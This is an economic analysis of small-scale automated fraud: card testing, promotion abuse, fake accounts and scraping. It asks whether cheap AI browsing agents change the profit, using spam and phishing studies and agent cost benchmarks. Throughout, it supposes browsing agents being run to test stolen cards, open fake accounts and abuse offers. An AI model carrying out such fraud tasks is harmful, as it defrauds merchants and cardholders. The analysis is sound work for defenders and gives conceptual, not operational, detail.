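# The Economics of Low-Value Automated Fraud When Browsing Agents Are Cheap

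## Four kinds of small-scale abuse and how their profit is counted

Low-value automated fraud uses software to make a very large number of small attempts to cheat a website or payment system, where each success earns between a fraction of a cent and a few dollars. A browsing agent, an AI model that operates a web browser to complete a task stated in ordinary language, can now fill in a form or go through a checkout for cents. Whether this makes small-scale abuse more profitable also depends on several costs and prices besides that of the software.

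Card testing, promotion abuse, fake accounts and scraping all use features that a site offers on purpose: a payment form, a discount box, a sign-up page and a public page. OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues threats to web software, classes them as automated departures from accepted behaviour and leaves attacks on single software flaws out of its list. The distinction affects costs because a shop can repair a flaw once but cannot remove its checkout to stop abuse.

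### What each kind of abuse earns

Card testing means making small or zero-value payments to check whether card details work. Stripe's merchant guide, *Protect yourself from card testing*, also calls it "carding", "account testing" and "enumeration". Visa uses "enumeration" for the mass, brute-force form in *Visa Announces Generative AI-Powered Fraud Solution to Combat Account Attacks*, a company announcement carried by FF News. The tester has a list of card numbers, bought or guessed, and does not know which are live. A successful attempt reveals only that a card works, and the tester can then make money by selling the card details or spending on the card. Many attempts yield nothing. According to PayPal's *Card testing fraud*, this is usually because the cardholder has locked the card, the account has closed, or the guessed number belongs to no real card.

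Promotion abuse is using a coupon, bonus or free trial more often than its terms allow. The profit is either a saving for the person who uses the offer or income for someone who resells it. Each attempt is worth little because the merchant sets the size of the offer. A $10 offer for new customers yields at most $10 per attempt, and store credit sells for less than its face value.

Nobody has drawn a clear line between this kind of abuse and ordinary bargain hunting. Mastercard's *three steps to prevent promo abuse and loyalty program fraud* (2022) describes promo abuse as a customer "taking advantage of a business's rewards, sales, and promotions", which would cover most careful shoppers. MediaPost's *Friendly Fraud Costs Businesses Billions Of Dollars* cites a study in which 52% of shoppers had tried an expired coupon and 63% had tried to combine offers that could not be combined, though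 some of them were surely just hoping it would work. Retailers also want bargain hunters to make an effort. Tuck School of Business' *Are Promo Codes Profitable?* explains that promo codes are aimed at people price-sensitive enough to bother using them. Even posting a private code in public "isn't always malicious", as Stripe's *Promo abuse* notes. Any total for losses to promotion abuse therefore depends on whose behaviour it includes.

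Fake accounts are accounts that one person or business opens in bulk while posing as many separate users. A Packt security handbook lists spam and misuse of the account itself among their purposes. They also enable other abuse, such as claiming a new-customer bonus many times, and Stripe's *Account and promotion abuse* notes that the two problems frequently overlap for this reason. The operator may use the accounts or sell them. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley judged the average value of email and social-network accounts to an attacker to be "quite low". He was referring to stolen accounts, which come with a real owner's contacts and history. A new account has neither, so it is probably worth even less.

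Scraping is the automated copying of data from web pages. OWASP's definition, as listed in F5's *Bots, Fraud, and the OWASP Automated Threats Project (Overview)*, is collecting a site's content or other data "for use elsewhere". The definition rightly leaves out permission, because scraping is often lawful. Search engines copy pages to index them, and price-comparison sites, journalists and academic researchers also copy public pages. Whether a given case is lawful depends on the country, the kind of data (personal details and copyrighted text raise different problems from prices), and how the copier got access. Whoever can use the collection profits from it, such as a rival tracking prices, a site republishing listings, or a company gathering text to train AI models. A single page is usually worth almost nothing to them, and the value comes from having thousands or millions.

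### How a card payment travels, and how it comes back

Card testing relies on the route a card payment takes, which also does much to determine who pays for fraud. The merchant sends the card details to its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments. The acquirer passes them through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the issuer, the cardholder's bank. The issuer checks whether the card is valid and whether the account is open and can cover the amount, then approves or declines the payment within seconds.

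A card tester needs only the issuer's reply, which comes before any money moves. For credit cards and signature debit cards, merchants send in their approved payments in batches, typically at least once a day, and the network then works out what each issuer owes and what each acquirer should receive (Herbst-Murphy 2013, *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*).

In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes a payment and the issuer, if the network's rules allow it, reverses the payment through the network and the acquirer. The merchant then accepts the loss or contests it, and the network decides any case the two sides cannot settle. *Chargebacks* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, 2016) uses records from October 2013 to September 2014 from companies that processed more than a fifth of American signature-based card payments. Visa and MasterCard payments had 1.6 chargebacks per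 10,000 sales, and merchants ended up liable for 70 to 80% of them.

Online merchants are more exposed to fraud losses than physical shops because it is harder for them to verify who is paying. Newer data support this, though they cover only debit cards from larger banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, merchants absorbed 65.1% of fraud losses on payments made without the card present, compared with 49.9% overall.

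### What a browsing agent does that a script does not

Automated abuse has long relied on scripts, which are fixed programs each written for one site. A script costs almost nothing per attempt, but it breaks when the site changes, and then someone has to repair it.

A browsing agent reads the current page and chooses its next action based on the task. If a site moves a button or adds a form field, the agent can usually carry on, and the same one-sentence instruction often works on other sites. The operator pays for new model computation at every step of every attempt. An agent therefore costs little to set up, whereas a script costs a good deal, but each agent run costs a few cents rather than almost nothing.

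Skill is part of the set-up cost. Michael Jabbara, a Visa executive, told American Banker (*Visa sounds the alarm on AI fraud*, 2026) that bad actors can now automate attacks "with far less technical expertise than was previously required". He was speaking of AI in general, and Visa sells fraud defences, but the observation fits browsing agents, where an instruction in ordinary language can replace technical skill.

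### The profit formula

Four quantities determine whether an attempt is profitable. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that succeed. The cash-out value, v, is the money the abuser gets from one success. The automation cost, c, is the cost of the software or labour for one attempt. The cost of other inputs, k, covers everything else an attempt uses up, such as a card record, an internet address, or a phone number to receive the code that many sites text to new users.

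Profit per attempt = p × v − (c + k)

Multiplying by the number of attempts, N, and subtracting the fixed costs, F, gives the profit of a whole campaign:

Campaign profit = N × [p × v − (c + k)] − F

This reasoning follows Herley's argument that a criminal who wants money must gain more on average than the attack costs. The average must include failed attempts, and the cost must include finding targets and turning access into money. (Here v is already net of cash-out costs.) Research on other crimes counts profit in a similar way. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017), on malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, adds up the profit from each victim and subtracts the fixed cost of running the malware.

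Setting profit per attempt to zero and solving for v gives the break-even value, the cash-out value at which an attempt just covers its cost:

Break-even value = (c + k) / p

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) applies this rule to published estimates. It puts the cost of an attack at $4,200, the chance that the attack encrypts any data at 54%, and the chance that a victim then pays at 56%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a success rate of about 30%, so the smallest ransom worth demanding is $4,200 / 0.3024, or $13,888.89. The average payout at the time was about 22 times higher, so ransomware could remain profitable even after a large rise in costs. Card testing and coupon abuse have much smaller margins, so a difference of a few cents can matter a great deal.

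Now suppose that automation becomes free. The cost per attempt falls from c + k to k. As a fraction of what it was, the saving is

c / (c + k)

and the break-even value falls by the same fraction, as long as p stays put. Free automation removes only the part of the cost that was automation. If c made up nine tenths of the cost of an attempt, the break-even value drops by 90%. If c made up one tenth, it drops by 10%, and hardly anyone's calculation changes.

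### An invented example

In this made-up example, which isn't specific to any one kind of abuse, a success is worth $2 and one attempt in ten succeeds, so an average attempt brings in 20 cents. The automation cost per attempt starts at 40 cents, perhaps because a person does the work by hand, and then falls to 2 cents.

| Other inputs (k) | Automation cost (c) | Total cost | Profit per attempt | Break-even value |
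|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 40 cents | 45 cents | −25 cents | $4.50 |
| 5 cents | 2 cents | 7 cents | +13 cents | $0.70 |
| 30 cents | 40 cents | 70 cents | −50 cents | $7.00 |
| 30 cents | 2 cents | 32 cents | −12 cents | $3.20 |

A large fall in the cost of automation matters when it turns an attempt's loss into a profit. When other inputs cost 5 cents, cheaper automation turns a loss of 25 cents into a gain of 13. When they cost 30 cents, the saving is the same 38 cents, but the attempt still loses 12 cents, and it would lose 10 cents even if automation were free.

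Profit per attempt leaves out fixed costs. In the 5-cent case, suppose the alternative to the agent is a script that costs $600 to write and effectively nothing to run. The script earns 15 cents per attempt and the agent earns 13. On a large site that can take 100,000 attempts, the script makes $14,400 and the agent makes $13,000. On a small site that can take 1,000, the script loses $450 and the agent makes $130. Their profits are equal at 30,000 attempts, so the agent's advantage, if it has one, is on targets too small to justify writing a script.

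*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes the corresponding argument about software flaws. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have mostly left small programs alone. Small websites may have been protected in a similar way, and cheap agents would weaken that protection.

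### Why p and v do not stay put

The example changes only the cost, c. In practice, abuse that becomes profitable draws a response, which first lowers the success rate, p. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) models this by adding the chance that the defender detects and blocks an attack. In that model, an attack stops being profitable once that chance reaches one minus the ratio of the attack's cost to its prize. With the example's invented cost of 45 cents and prize of $2, the defender has to block 77.5% of attempts. At a cost of 7 cents, the defender has to block 96.5%. Cheap automation therefore makes the defender's job much harder, but defenders can still make the abuse unprofitable. The example's 10% success rate can fall by about two thirds before the gain disappears.

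Defenders do respond. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) records a 13% rise over six months in the number of distinct enumeration attacks its network blocked, and a 16% year-on-year fall in enumeration losses in the second half of 2025. These are Visa's own figures about its own defences, and they cannot show how many attempts got through unnoticed.

The cash-out value can also fall. Attacks that reach many targets are hard to hide, and Herley points out that their visibility alerts other would-be attackers as well as defenders. If several people find that the same kind of account or confirmed card sells for $2, they will all sell more of them and the price will drop, as happens in other crimes that are easy to enter. Even a single operator can face diminishing gains, because a shop has only so many bonuses to give away. Fruböse and Hetzel's framework for costing repeated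 attacks accounts for this by letting gains level off as attempts increase.

Moderate drops in the success rate and the price can together eliminate the profit. In the 5-cent case, if defenders cut the success rate from 10% to 7% and competition halves the price to $1, the average attempt brings in 7 cents and costs 7 cents.

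## What studies of spam and cybercrime found about profit at scale

Spam is the best-documented test of whether cheap attempts bring large profits. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and around 2010 several research groups measured what the emails earned. Filters and payment systems have changed a lot since then, so the dollar figures are dated, but the limits the researchers found on p, v and k are less so.

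### One sale in 12 million emails

For years nobody outside the business knew how often spam led to a purchase. IBM's Joshua Corman had claimed that spam from the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers under one group's control, made "millions and millions of dollars every day". *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich et al., 2008) measured the rate from inside the network. Storm's computers received their instructions through relays, and the researchers ran eight of their own, which replaced the links in the spam with links to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. Visitors could fill a shopping basket, but the checkout button led to an error page. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

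| Stage of the pharmacy campaign (26 days) | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to check out | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 baskets came to $2,731.88, or nearly $100 each. The success rate, p, was about one in 12.4 million, and a million emails brought in $7.86. The shop and the sender probably shared that money, and if each took half, the sender earned about $3.93 per million emails. Hiring someone to send a million emails cost a little under $80. At that price, a sender needed to earn almost $1,000 per sale to break even, but an even split gave them about $49.

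Storm's operators kept sending anyway. The researchers' explanation is that the operators probably ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid nobody for delivery. Their main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers. The eight relays handled roughly 1.5% of the network, which implies sales of about $3.5 million a year for the whole network, or $1.75 million after the split. That is a good income for a small team that already owns a botnet, but far less than millions a day.

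The estimate is based on only 28 people, whose cards were never charged. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other settings, and their own rates differed greatly between offers. In another Storm campaign, which offered a free electronic postcard, about one email in 265,000 led someone to run the campaign's program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. That rate was nearly fifty times the pharmacy campaign's, though both campaigns used the same network in the same spring.

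### Banks were harder to replace than botnets

Much of the same team then traced the payments behind spam. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and visited the sites behind them. They attempted 120 purchases from shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and banks authorised 76 of the payments. The payment records showed that the shops used only 13 acquirers, the banks that process payments for merchants. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam.

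Levchenko and colleagues judged each link in the chain behind spam sales by the cost of replacing it plus the sales lost in the meantime. By that measure, payment was by far the most costly link to lose. A new merchant account took days or weeks to open, and the payment companies that offered faster routes held back part of the seller's money in case of trouble. Web addresses and servers were much easier to replace. A single registrar, a company that sells web addresses, had registered almost 40% of the advertised sites, but that concentration did not make it a bottleneck, because a spammer could buy a new address from another registrar for under a dollar.

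The researchers went on placing orders for four months. Many shops kept the same bank, and most of the others moved between banks already on the list. Only one new bank appeared, but three of the largest pharmacy programmes moved to it at about the same time, so shops had few banks to use but could still find a new one. The researchers proposed that American issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to the listed banks. A few test purchases could update such a list faster than a shop could find another bank.

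In the profit formula, this limits v, the cash-out value. A spammer whose shop cannot take cards earns nothing from a successful email, however little it cost to send.

The supply of accomplices similarly limits theft from bank accounts. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* points out that banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud. A thief with a stolen password therefore needs an accomplice who will accept the reversible transfer and pass the money on in a form the bank cannot recall. Each accomplice can handle only one or two transfers. Stolen passwords are so much more plentiful than accomplices that sellers ask fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

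Criminals can get around cash-out limits, though. In the same article, Herley ranked bank passwords as the best consumer asset to steal and mentioned ransomware in only one sentence. Seven years later, the average ransom was far above the break-even value calculated in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*. Ransomware gangs had moved from households to companies, which were richer, and when victims send a ransom themselves in cryptocurrency, no bank has to approve the payment.

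### Easy entry drives returns down

In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) attribute phishers' low earnings to the number of people competing for the same money. Phishers send fake messages that lead people to type their passwords into an imitation of a real site. The paper compares phishing to fishing in open waters, where nobody owns the fish, so boats keep arriving as long as the average catch is worth more than the cost of a trip, and the stock shrinks. Phishers likewise draw on a limited pool, because money that one has stolen is no longer there for the next, and victims who have lost money guard the rest more carefully.

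Let E be the total effort of all phishers, H(E) the money they take together, and a the cost of one unit of effort, which is mostly the wage a phisher could have earned elsewhere. H(E) rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls as the pool empties. New phishers arrive until the average return equals the cost:

H(E) / E = a

At that point phishers as a whole earn exactly what phishing costs them. If a better tool cuts the cost to b, its first users profit for a while, until others copy them, total effort grows, and the average return drops to b. Herley and Florêncio conclude that the easier phishing becomes, the less money phishers take in total.

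The conclusion depends on the starting level of activity. As an invented example, suppose each attempt earns 100 cents, minus one cent for every million attempts that all abusers together make in a year.

| Cost per attempt | Attempts a year | Total taken |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 20 million | $16 million |
| 50 cents | 50 million | $25 million |
| 10 cents | 90 million | $9 million |
| 2 cents | 98 million | $1.96 million |

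The abusers as a group break even in every row. Below 50 cents, a fall in cost brings more attempts but less money, while above 50 cents it brings more of both. Herley and Florêncio place phishing well past the peak, partly because a survey by the research firm Gartner had found that 66% of people had already received a phishing email. They allow that an activity can stay short of the peak if its costs are too high or something keeps newcomers out. This exception matters for a new technology, because an abuse that almost nobody could afford starts in the top row, and cheaper automation then raises the total before lowering it.

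It is hard to say how long the profitable years last. The pair considered the objection that phishing was too new to have settled down, and replied with the example of the Klondike gold rush. News of the gold reached Seattle in July 1897, more than 100,000 people set out for it within six months, and the gold was largely gone by the summer of 1899.

The evidence for low earnings in "A Profitless Endeavor" is thinner than its theory. The paper multiplies 165 million American internet users by the 0.37% who typed a password into a phishing site in a year, assumes that half of those lost money, and puts each loss at $200. The total is $61 million, about a fiftieth of Gartner's estimate, or some $540 for each of the 113,000 participants whom other researchers had counted in one underground marketplace. However, $200 was the median loss in Gartner's survey, and using the median understates the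 total when a few victims lose a great deal. With the survey's average loss of $886, the total is about $270 million.

A single answer can distort the average loss in a survey. In a Federal Trade Commission survey on identity theft, one respondent who claimed to have lost $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. The Commission's researchers left that answer out because it did not fit the rest of the interview. Even the $270 million estimate of phishing losses is roughly a tenth of Gartner's, so the finding that phishing paid much less than people thought holds whichever estimate is used.

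Phishing can remain common even if it pays badly. Some phishers hope to get lucky, and others believe press stories about easy money and blame themselves for poor results. When some give up, newcomers who have read the same stories replace them. A growing number of attempts is therefore weak evidence of growing profit, and in a crowded trade it may mean that profit is falling. The attempts still do some harm to the sites and users they target, whatever the phishers earn.

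### Why most possible attacks never happen

Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) starts from the fact that about a fifth of users choose a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but far fewer lose money to hackers each year. This implies that attackers do not exploit every weakness.

The answer is that someone who attacks a crowd earns the average over the whole crowd. In slightly simplified notation, the expected gain from attacking N users is

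(1 − S) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(N)

where pᵢ is the chance that the attack works on user i, Gᵢ is what that user is worth, C(N) is the cost of reaching all N users, and S is the chance that a bank or website stops the fraud afterwards. This is the formula p × v − (c + k) written out for a population, with a separate term for the provider's own checks. S can be high even when users are careless, because the attacker must get past every check and the provider needs only one of them to work.

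Careless users can escape an attack because it is unprofitable on average. A small share of users have their dog's name as their password, and a program can discover the name for only a small share of those. These users would be easy victims, but the attacker does not know who they are and would have to pay to search for everyone else's dogs as well.

Sometimes an attack works, but other attackers have already reached the same accounts. Judging by one large leaked list, the ten most common passwords open about 2% of accounts. Everyone who tries those ten gets into the same accounts, so if m attackers do, each can expect about 1/m of the money. The simplest methods attract the most competition, so returns fall quickly when many people use cheap software against the same easy targets.

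Choosing targets more carefully is difficult when few of them are profitable. Suppose one target in 10,000 would pay off, and the attacker needs at least one success in every 20 tries to make a profit. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates that the attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. For comparison, a mammogram gives a positive result about 14.5 times as often for women with cancer as for women without it, after decades of research and millions of known cases. Criminals have far less data to learn from. They must either waste most of their effort on false positives (targets that look promising but yield nothing) or attack only the few most obvious targets and miss most of the profitable ones.

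False positives also explain why a scammer may prefer an unbelievable story. In the scam that promises a foreign fortune in return for an advance payment, sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that the scammer must conduct by hand. Sensible people who reply, become suspicious and never pay waste the scammer's time, and an unbelievable story discourages them from replying.

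Cheaper attempts relax this limit. The share of attempts that must succeed is (c + k) / v, and the sign must be more common among profitable targets than among unprofitable ones by a factor of roughly that share divided by the share of all targets that are profitable. In a hypothetical case where a success is worth $2, an attempt costs 10 cents and one target in 10,000 is profitable, the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, so the required ratio is 500. If the cost falls to 1 cent, one success in 200 is enough and the ratio falls to 50, which is still well above the mammogram's.

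### Buying the inputs ready-made

Storm's operators seem to have done nearly everything themselves. By 2010 that was no longer necessary. Botnet owners were renting out their networks and other sellers offered web addresses, hosting and infected computers, so one person could specialise in a single input. Levchenko and colleagues cite prices of about $200 per thousand infected computers in Western countries and $5 to $10 per thousand in Asia.

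A market of this kind turns much of the fixed cost, F, into a small charge per attempt, k. Newcomers can rent a botnet without knowing how to build one, so more people can enter, and by the fishing-ground argument their returns fall towards the cost of the inputs. The sellers of those inputs may do better, since *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* suggests that infrastructure specialists probably keep much of the value.

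In Herley and Florêncio's account, some sellers are experienced phishers who made little money from phishing and now rent their tools to people who don't yet know how little it earns. A buyer who overestimates the return will pay more for a tool than they can earn with it. Spam prices are at least consistent with this, since customers were paying nearly $80 to send a million emails when a million of Storm's brought in less than $8.

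Buying inputs also creates a shared weakness. If thousands of abusers depend on the same few sellers, whatever raises those sellers' costs raises k for all their customers at once, whereas a site that blocks one abuser affects only that abuser. This makes it useful to identify the input that abusers commonly buy for each kind of abuse.

### The argument for small targets

The older studies mostly suggest that cheap attempts earn little. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, gives the strongest reason to think that language models could change this. The blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, sets out its simplified formula:

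value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

The last term is the fixed cost that has kept attackers away from programs with few users, and the argument is that language models will sharply reduce it.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula assumes that profit per victim stays constant, and the studies of spam and phishing found most of the problems in that assumption. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 1,000 small programs, each of which would yield $300, and that preparing an attack on one costs $600. Attacking any of them would lose money. If the preparation cost falls to $30, all 1,000 become profitable, for a total gain of $270,000. But if the attacker can turn only $60,000 a month into usable money, for the reasons that limit the password thief, he can profit from only 200 programs a month and makes $54,000. Free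 preparation would add only $6,000 to that. After the first large fall in cost, the attacker's income depends mainly on how much he can cash out, and further savings on software add little.

Competition is a weaker objection to Carlini's argument than it first appears. Florêncio and Herley described a world in which, for spam and phishing, "there are no un-contacted populations". The users of small programs are such a population, and they belong in the top row of the table, where a lower cost raises the total taken. Other attackers will have the same models and will follow, but thousands of scattered small targets take longer to crowd than a list of ten passwords. The older findings therefore allow for a real increase in losses among small targets, though each attacker's gains would shrink over time.

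### What carries over to browsing agents

Spam's success rate does not carry over to browsing agents. It measured how often a stranger could be persuaded to buy pills, whereas a sign-up form or a checkout responds automatically. An agent's success rate depends on the site's checks and could be thousands of times higher than one in 12 million, as it would have to be for the agent to break even. At the 2 cents per attempt of the earlier invented example, an attempt costs 250 times as much as an email sent at $80 per million. To earn back that 2 cents from a $49 commission, an agent would need one success in about 2,450 attempts. Storm's kind of business would therefore lose money with browsing agents at spam's success rate.

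The older work also classifies attacks by how their costs grow, and browsing agents don't fit the classification well. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds little to the cost, as with spam, and non-scalable if the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that anyone who must spend effort on each user has to pick users worth more than the average, which is possible only where wealth is visible and very unevenly spread. A browsing agent is non-scalable by the first paper's definition, since its operator pays for every step of every attempt. But the second paper's argument depends on attention to one target being expensive because a person has to give it. If that attention costs a few cents, the target may need to be worth only slightly more than the average.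 Of the older conclusions, cheap agents cast the most doubt on the one that people and sites too ordinary to deserve individual attention are safe.

The cash-out limit should still apply to abusers who use agents if they have to sell something. An agent can open accounts or test stolen cards, but it does not supply a buyer for the accounts or a way to keep the money from the cards. Other abusers have nothing to sell. A shopper who claims the same discount five times pays less, and a company that copies a rival's prices uses them itself. Their v does not depend on a bank or a black market, so they get the full benefit of a fall in c.

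Returns should fall in agent fraud too, perhaps faster than in phishing, because an instruction in ordinary language is easy to copy. The first people to use agents on a generous offer may do well until others find it or the merchant withdraws it. On large, well-known sites that scripts already exploit, latecomers may earn little more than the cost of their attempts. Small sites that nobody thought worth a script are likely to see more attempts and larger losses at first.

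## What a browsing agent costs per task and what it replaces

The profit formula requires a value for c, the automation cost of one attempt. Public tests of browsing agents cover ordinary errands, such as filtering a shop's products or booking an appointment. Costs in these tests range from under a cent to more than $10 a task, depending mostly on the model and the length of the task.

### What agents cost in 2025

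The most detailed early figures come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a project led by Princeton researchers. It describes 21,730 agent runs on nine tests, which cost about $40,000 in all. In one test, Online Mind2Web, agents carry out 300 everyday tasks on 136 popular live websites. Scores on the project's *Online Mind2Web* page move in steps of a third of a percentage point, which fits a test of 300 tasks. Dividing each run's total bill by 300 gives the cost per task.

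| Model and scaffold | Total cost | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | $1,577.26 | 40.0% | $5.26 | $13.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SeeAct | $246.18 | 36.7% | $0.82 | $2.24 |
| GPT-5, SeeAct | $171.07 | 42.3% | $0.57 | $1.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Browser-Use | $8.83 | 29.0% | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, SeeAct | $5.03 | 26.7% | $0.02 | $0.06 |

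The scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic around the model, determines how much of each page the model reads and how often. Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than six times as much with one scaffold as with the other, and scored about three points higher.

Most of the expense comes from reading, because an agent rereads the page at every step and model companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. According to the project's page on *Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025)*, a million input tokens cost $3, so $5.26 would pay for about 1.75 million tokens if the model only read. Prices also differ widely between models. Kapoor and colleagues put Gemini 2.0 Flash at 10 cents per million input tokens and Claude Opus 4.1 at $15. They skipped Opus 4.1 on this test because they expected it to cost about $20,000, or $67 a task.

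These reported costs are probably too high. The project's maintainers announced on 5 October 2026 that their software had counted some model responses twice, which exactly doubled the reported cost of the affected models. They have not corrected the figures or marked which rows are wrong, so the $1,577 run may have cost $789, or $2.63 a task. The figures also leave out caching discounts, which model companies give on text a model has already processed. Neither problem changes the ranking much, because the most expensive run in the table cost over 300 times as much as the cheapest.

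### Cost per success

The last column is the cost per task divided by the share of tasks completed. If an agent completes 40% of its tasks, a success takes 2.5 tries on average, so at $5.26 per try it costs about $13. The column gives the break-even value (c + k) / p with k set to zero.

The division is correct for someone who can retry after a failure, but retrying helps only if failures are partly random. An agent that cannot handle a particular page will fail on it every time. The user must also be able to tell that a run failed, which takes effort when the agent wrongly reports success.

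Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, an error that would cost an ordinary customer far more than the model's fee. But someone who loses only the fee when an agent fails is better off with the cheap model, even though it fails 71% of the time, because it costs 10 cents per success, compared with $1.35 for GPT-5.

The other inputs, k, can reverse that choice, because every failed try uses them up too. If each try also used inputs worth $2 (an invented figure), a success would cost about $7.00 with Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Browser-Use scaffold and $6.07 with GPT-5, so the more expensive model would be cheaper per success. The two cost the same per success when k is about $1.15. Expensive inputs therefore push people towards better, more expensive agents, and c does not fall as far as the cheapest price suggests.

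An agent's completion rate in a test also differs from p in the profit formula, because a site may still reject a form that the agent filled in perfectly. If an agent completes 80% of its attempts and one in ten completed attempts earns money, p is 8%.

### Prices from late 2025 to October 2026

Browser Use, the company behind one of the two scaffolds in Princeton's test, published its own measurements in *Celebrating One Year of Progress in Browser Agents*, a post from about the end of 2025. The company reports that the average cost of a task fell over the year from 39.2 cents with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 1.9 cents with its own model. Accuracy rose from 71.8% to 82.0%, and the average time fell from 123 seconds to 33.4. The cost per successful task therefore fell from about 55 cents to 2.3 cents.

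The company replaced a large general model with one of its own and also improved the surrounding software, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The post describes the tasks only as simple, so readers can't check how well they represent other work. Princeton's cheapest runs had already cost 2 or 3 cents a task with a model released in February 2025, which suggests that attempts were cheap quite early. The improvement over the year was in how often cheap attempts succeeded, though Browser Use still called reliability the "biggest pain point".

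Harder tasks remained expensive. *Browser Agent Benchmark* (Yue, 2026) describes a Browser Use test of 100 difficult tasks that cost about $100 per run in January 2026, or $1 a task. In June the company ran the same tasks with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which completed 80% of them. That run cost $580.87, or $5.81 a task and $7.26 per success, which is more than the 2025 cost per task in the most expensive row of the Princeton table.

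The company's newest table, in Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026), dates from 29 October 2026 and covers 180 long tasks on live websites. These are some of its 40 settings:

| Model and setting | Score out of 100 | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 81.3 | $1.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 77.9 | $10.77 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version), low | 74.0 | 12 cents |
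| Browser Use's own agent | 72.9 | 11 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.1, high | 72.0 | $5.19 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | 64.3 | 7.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 45.6 | 2.7 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, low | 36.2 | 1.3 cents |

The top score cost about 18 times as much as Browser Use's own agent for 8.4 more points. Below 11 cents, scores drop quickly.

The score is the average mark a language model gives after checking each task against a list of weighted criteria. An agent that does three quarters of every task and finishes none could score 75, so dividing cost by the score would not give a cost per success. Yue, writing about the January test, had preferred pass-or-fail verdicts because language models tend to give middling marks to both successes and failures. Browser Use also tested its own agent in its own software and the other companies' models in a different program, which may have helped its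 result. An OpenAI model did the marking, and the top four entries in the ranking were also OpenAI models, though that may be a coincidence.

*WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), from nekuda, a company that builds payment software for AI agents, reports still lower prices. On 20 August 2026, nekuda ran ten methods on 49 short tasks across eight sites, for a total of 2,352 runs costing $175.62. Three methods had a median cost of about half a cent. Those three, and two others with medians of about a cent, relied on WebMCP, which lets a site give agents direct commands for searching or booking so that they don't have to read its pages.

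Agents that read the site's pages or screenshots of them had median costs of 2 to 11 cents and succeeded in 84% to 94% of runs, compared with 97% or 98% with WebMCP. Direct commands cut costs by a factor of 6 for tasks of one or two steps and nearly 12 for transactions of 8 to 15 steps, because an agent without them rereads the page at each step. The half-cent price is available only if the site offers these commands. An owner who doesn't want automated visitors need not offer them, so 2 to 11 cents is the more relevant range for c in most abuse.

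Median costs also understate the effect of expensive failures. In one task, agents had to list a studio's services. The two most expensive screenshot-based methods failed all twelve tries at about 25 cents each, while an agent that read the page's structure succeeded every time for less than a cent. Someone paying for thousands of runs pays the average per run, which was 7.5 cents across the whole test.

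### Costs outside the model's bill

Browser Use's table includes only model costs, not web searches, marking, or the computers that run the browser and the test. Browser Use's *Pricing Overview* lists browser time at 6 cents an hour and a 1-cent fee to start a task. The company's own agent took a median of 9.2 minutes per task in the October test, which adds about 0.9 cents of browser time. With the starting fee, the cost per task rises from 11 cents to roughly 13.

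If a person paid $15 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each result, that adds 12.5 cents per task, which is more than the agent itself costs. A shop that automates its bookkeeping has to pay for these checks, but someone who makes thousands of attempts and needs only a few to work can often skip them, because they will notice the successes anyway.

None of the tests bought the phone numbers, card records or internet addresses that abuse uses up. The measured model cost is therefore a fair estimate of c for an ordinary task, but it can't be used to estimate k.

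### When an agent is cheaper than a script

Since a script's cost is nearly all fixed and an agent's is nearly all per task, the two cost the same at

N = F / c

where N is the number of tasks over some period, F is what the script costs in that period, and c is the agent's cost per task.

Take an ordinary job, checking a rival shop's prices, and suppose that keeping the script working costs $200 a year. At 11 cents a task, the agent is cheaper up to 200 / 0.11, or about 1,800 checks a year. The answer is very sensitive to the agent's price:

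| Agent's cost per task | Tasks a year at which a $200 script costs the same |
|---|---|
| $1.92 | 104 |
| 11 cents | 1,818 |
| 1.9 cents | 10,526 |
| 0.5 cents | 40,000 |

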